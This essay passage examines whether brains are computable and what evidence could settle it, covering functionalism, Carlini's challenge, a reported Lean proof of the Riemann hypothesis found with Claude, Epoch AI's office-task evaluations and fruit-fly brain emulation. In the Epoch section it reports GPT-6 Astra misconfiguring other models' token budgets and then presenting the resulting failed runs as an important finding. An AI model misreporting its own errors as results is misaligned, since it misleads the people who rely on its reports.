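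Fleming is less willing to separate ability from consciousness. He was responding to a *Nature* article in which Seth, Block and Tononi argued that AI running on silicon is unlikely to become conscious, however intelligent it gets. They define intelligence as doing things or performing functions. Fleming objects that any ability an experiment could measure would then count only as intelligence, which rules out conscious AI before anyone does an experiment. Research on people has linked consciousness to particular functions, such as making information widely available across the brain and monitoring one's own thoughts. Fleming thinks finding these functions in a machine would at least be relevant to whether it is conscious.

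### The further premise

To get from computability to consciousness, the argument needs this form:

1. A predictor can carry out the same computation as a brain.
2. Any system that carries out that computation has the same experience, whatever it is made of.
3. So a predictor can have the same experience as a brain.

The second step is computational functionalism. Turing's universal machine, Deutsch's principle and the approximation theorem concern what machines can compute, so none of them supports it. Searle and Seth reject it, and it conflicts with integrated information theory. All three positions are compatible with a machine that matches everything a person says and does.

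If a predictor matches only a brain's outputs, the first step is also unproved, because different computations can give the same outputs. The argument would then need the stronger premise that the right outputs are enough for experience, however a system produces them, and Block's table is a good reason to doubt that premise.

Many AI researchers seem to expect something like the second step to hold. In a 2024 survey of 582 of them, cited in the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's draft book *AI and Consciousness*, 70 percent expected conscious AI by 2100. The survey measured what researchers believe and didn't test whether the premise is true.

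A claim about moral status needs another premise, usually that a being matters morally because it can have experiences. Seth accepts this premise. Fleming suggests instead that moral status may depend on biological features such as frailty and the need to maintain a body. On that view, a machine could have all the mental functions we associate with consciousness and still have no moral status.

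## What evidence each side would accept

No test of behaviour can show that a brain does something uncomputable. Any test produces a finite record of situations and responses, and a program can reproduce that record by looking up each response in a table. Suppose a woman says she can solve the halting problem in her head, and she correctly tells researchers which of a thousand programs will eventually stop. A program that stores those thousand answers would do equally well.

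A longer test wouldn't settle the question. If she kept being right about programs that no known method can handle, a table written afterwards would explain her answers poorly, since it couldn't predict the next one. But she might be using an unknown method that fails only on programs longer than any in the test. The researchers also couldn't check all her answers. If she says that a program runs for ever and nobody can prove it, waiting will never confirm it.

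Behaviour can't strictly prove that a brain is computable either, because infinitely many uncomputable functions also fit any finite record of behaviour. But if a short program keeps predicting new behaviour correctly, that is ordinary scientific evidence that the process is computable, because an uncomputable function that matched the program in every test would explain nothing more.

Evidence for an uncomputable brain would have to come from physics. Someone would need a theory that includes an uncomputable process, passes tests unrelated to minds, and applies to something neurons do that affects behaviour. Penrose's theory partly meets these requirements because it predicts how long quantum states last before gravity makes them collapse, which physicists could test on small objects in a laboratory. But confirming the collapse times wouldn't show that the outcomes are uncomputable, because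 random outcomes with the same probabilities would look the same. Physicists would have to infer the uncomputability from a theory they already had other reasons to trust.

### Naming a test in advance

Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, asks anyone who thinks language models have a fundamental limit to commit to a specific thing models will never do, and to admit being wrong if a model does it. Carlini once held such views too, and around 2021 was fairly sure that next-token prediction would never produce an internal model of the world or more than a few coherent paragraphs, but later gave up both beliefs.

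Few people in the debate about brains have said what evidence they would accept, so most of the tests below are inferred from what each position claims.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it | Whose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | A program can approximate everything in the brain that affects behaviour | A well-supported physical theory with an uncomputable process that brains use | Inferred |
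| Parity of units | Networks of artificial units can do what neurons do | Something neurons contribute to behaviour that no such network can imitate | Inferred |
| Uncomputable brain | Some process in neurons has results that no program can compute | An accurate emulation of a human brain on an ordinary computer | Inferred |
| Unmodellable brain | Models fail on constantly renewed tests that differ from their training data | A model that stays reliable as its situation keeps changing | Prediction is Landgrebe and Smith's own |
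| Need for a body | A system trained only on text fails sensitive enough tests of what words refer to | A text-only system that passes them | Prediction is Bender and Koller's own |
| Unlearnability | No practical training on human behaviour produces a program that matches it | A trained program that does match it | Inferred |

Deutsch holds that well-tested theories support the simulation principle when they obey it. We can infer a test for universality from this view, since a well-tested theory that broke the principle should count as evidence against it.

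Landgrebe and Smith come closest to naming a test. They predict that machines will fail on non-ergodic data that developers hold back from training, keep renewing and can't optimise for. They are also confident that no learning system can stay reliable while its situation keeps changing, and that no one can design an evaluation that detects this reliability without becoming a target for developers.

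If no such evaluation is possible, no result could prove them wrong, because they could attribute any success to optimisation and still count any failure as evidence for their view. A fairer evaluation would fix the scoring and the pass mark in advance and use questions about events that haven't happened yet, since developers can't train on those.

Bender and Koller's prediction has already failed for arithmetic. No test could refute their other claim, that text can't teach meaning. Harnad's standard for a grounded robot is easier to apply in principle, because it depends only on what the robot can do and say over a lifetime.

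For unlearnability, it is hard to define what a trained program would have to match. Guerzhoy suggests that nobody should be able to tell the system's language from a person's in any context, even in conversation with experts who check its knowledge and reasoning. Not every sceptic would accept that standard. Guerzhoy also expects any demonstration of a human-level system to come before a formal proof that such a system is possible.

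### A proof that nobody had written

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a smooth estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

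A proof this long might establish something slightly different from the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean's own checker went through all 175,187 parts of the library without rejecting any.

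Claude worked with Levent Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two days after the release, nobody yet understood the proof, according to Cornelißen's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026).

If mathematical insight means finding the ideas that make a hard proof work, it is no longer plausible that machines lack it. Blind search could never have produced this proof. A program can in principle find any formal proof by trying every possible text, but a single line of 50 characters, each chosen from 100, allows 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Alpöge's guidance may explain some of the choices that led to the proof, but not those in the last part, where Claude was ahead.

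In March 2025 Carlini called generating new knowledge perhaps the last barrier that language models might not cross, while noting that "new" is hard to define. A proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years is new by any reasonable definition. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced another such result in September, saying it had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about the equations for flowing fluids, and had written out its results in Lean. Both problems are among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

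The Riemann proof doesn't answer Lucas and Penrose, whose argument is about a machine's own Gödel sentence. They agree that machines can derive theorems in a formal system, and this proof is such a derivation. But part of their argument's appeal came from the impression that mathematicians find proofs in a way no machine can, and there is now much less reason to believe this. Someone can still define insight as a conscious experience of seeing why a theorem is true. Under that definition, neither finding a proof nor failing to find one could be evidence about whether a machine has insight.

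The proof also contradicts a literal reading of Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about token sequences absent from the training data, since nobody had a proof to include there. However, they distinguish systems that explicit equations can describe from complex ones such as people and societies. The proof does not refute their main claim, which is about open and changing situations, because mathematics has fixed rules and a computer can check the answer.

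### Ordinary office work

Models do less well on everyday work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it sets for employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task to the model. In the October 2026 round, described in Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), six models tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The two highest scorers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

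*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six, including the two that top Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard on any task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why a score of 65 percent still means a failed task. In one October experiment, GPT-6 Astra's task was to test other models. It set their token budget too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee would have to notice a mistake like that before anyone could use the rest of the work. In general, models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgment.

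The list of tasks also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. "None on any task" therefore applies only to tasks that models hadn't already learned to do.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

The Riemann proof and Epoch's results, which came out within days of each other, don't conflict. A success bears more directly on whether a predictor could in principle do what a brain does, because one system that does something is enough to show that it is possible. A failure shows only that a particular model, with its training, prompt and tools, didn't do it. GPT-2, for example, failed at simple sums that GPT-3 could do with the same basic design. Carlini describes this as the difference between "can not" and "currently do not". Landgrebe and Smith agree that failed benchmarks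 don't prove their claim, because it concerns every possible machine and a benchmark tests only a few existing ones.

A success is evidence only about the task the system did. A proof in number theory doesn't show that a program can notice when a friend is upset. A success can also mislead if the answers were in the training data, though that couldn't explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Landgrebe and Smith cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, which found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

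If several generations of models, each trained with more data and computing power than the last, kept failing at the same kind of task, that would be some evidence that this sort of training doesn't teach it. Two rounds of Epoch's test, a month apart, are too few to show such a pattern.

### Models that predict brain activity

Researchers have also begun to compare programs with the brain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars to train networks on recordings of brain activity. They hope that more data will keep improving the networks, as it did with language models. In 2026, Meta, Stanford University and the brain-implant company Neuralink, among others, released or started building such "foundation models" of human or mouse brains.

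In November 2026 the neuroscientists Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity also explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

Prediction is enough to establish the computability premise. If a program gives the right probabilities for what a group of neurons will do in every situation, those neurons are doing something computable, even if nobody understands how the program works. Understanding how it works matters more for deciding whether it has the same internal organisation as the brain. The body matters to both questions because an animal's actions change what it senses next. A model that predicts recordings well may become inaccurate once its own errors affect its input.

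### Flies in software

Whole-brain emulation goes further and tries to reproduce a particular nervous system, neuron by neuron. It usually starts with a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers published one for the 139,255 neurons of an adult female fruit fly's brain in 2024. In September 2026 they added a map of a male's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that carries signals to and from the body.

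In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, showed a simulation of a female fly's brain controlling a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the simulated fly walking, turning and grooming its antennae. The simulation can't learn or remember anything because the strengths of its connections never change, so it can't reproduce a real fly's ability to learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock.

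Realistic movement is weak evidence that a simulation works like the animal. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues showed this in *The digital sphinx* (2026) by connecting a worm's nervous system to a fly's body. Worms have no legs, so they trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked much like a real fly, but they call it "biologically meaningless" because the training had supplied whatever the worm's brain lacked.

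The same doubt applies in part to other models that rely on training. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's real wiring as a controller and trained it by reinforcement learning. The controller needed less training than networks with other wiring. This suggests the wiring is useful for moving a fly's body, but it doesn't show that the trained controller works the way the fly's brain does.

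A better test compares activity inside the simulation with activity in living animals. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a model that Mason McGill of the Janelia research campus presented in November. McGill's team linked the fly's motor neurons to its 96 leg muscles, and its sensory neurons to thousands of bristles and other receptors. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, the neurons that carry signals down from the brain showed patterns like those in live flies making similar movements. Activating these neurons while the digital fly walked forward also made it turn. The worm-fly hybrid couldn't pass this kind of test because it doesn't contain the fly's neurons.

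None of these systems is a complete emulation. Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. The article explains that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long its signals take or how each neuron responds to electrical input. A 2024 simulation by Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties and used a single constant, found by trial and error, to set the strength of every connection. It still reproduced some simple behaviours.

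Mineault also looked into popular videos from September 2026 in which a simulated fly brain appears to play video games. One fly had trained on a single track of the rhythm game Beat Saber, hardly used its vision and couldn't play other tracks. Mineault wrote that getting an intact connectome to run the whole loop from sensing to moving was still a research problem. In October, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reported progress on that problem without training the network.

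### What a working emulation would test

The most direct test of the premise that what a brain does is computable would be to emulate an animal's brain on an ordinary computer and check whether the emulation gives the right probabilities for the animal's actions and the activity of its neurons. A language model can show that particular tasks are computable, one at a time, and may do them in a way no brain does. A successful emulation would cover everything the brain does in the situations tested, including abilities nobody had thought to list.

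A working emulation of an animal's brain would also count against several objections. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody could obtain an adequate model of a whole brain, but this would be one. If the emulation left out quantum states in microtubules and still matched the animal's behaviour, those states would not affect behaviour in any way that a program can't reproduce. If its artificial neurons did what real ones do, that would support parity.

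An animal doesn't respond exactly the same way twice, so the emulation doesn't have to match it exactly. Researchers could split repeated trials of the same animal into two halves and measure how much the halves differ. The emulation passes if its responses differ from the animal's by no more than the two halves do from each other. The test should include situations that researchers didn't use to build the emulation, such as silencing a group of neurons or teaching the animal something new.

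Emulating a fly's brain would still leave doubt about whether a human brain can be emulated. Penrose's argument is about human understanding, which a fly presumably lacks. The human brain also has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. Mineault notes that fly brains are all wired much alike, and that learning determines far more of what the mammalian cortex does. To emulate a particular person, researchers would therefore need to measure how learning had changed that person's synapses, and no existing brain map records this.

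If a brain emulation failed, the most likely reason would be a missing measurement or an overly simple neuron model. Researchers could fill in the missing details and see whether the errors shrank. If the errors instead kept coming from one process in the neurons that known physics couldn't account for, physicists would know where to look for an uncomputable process.
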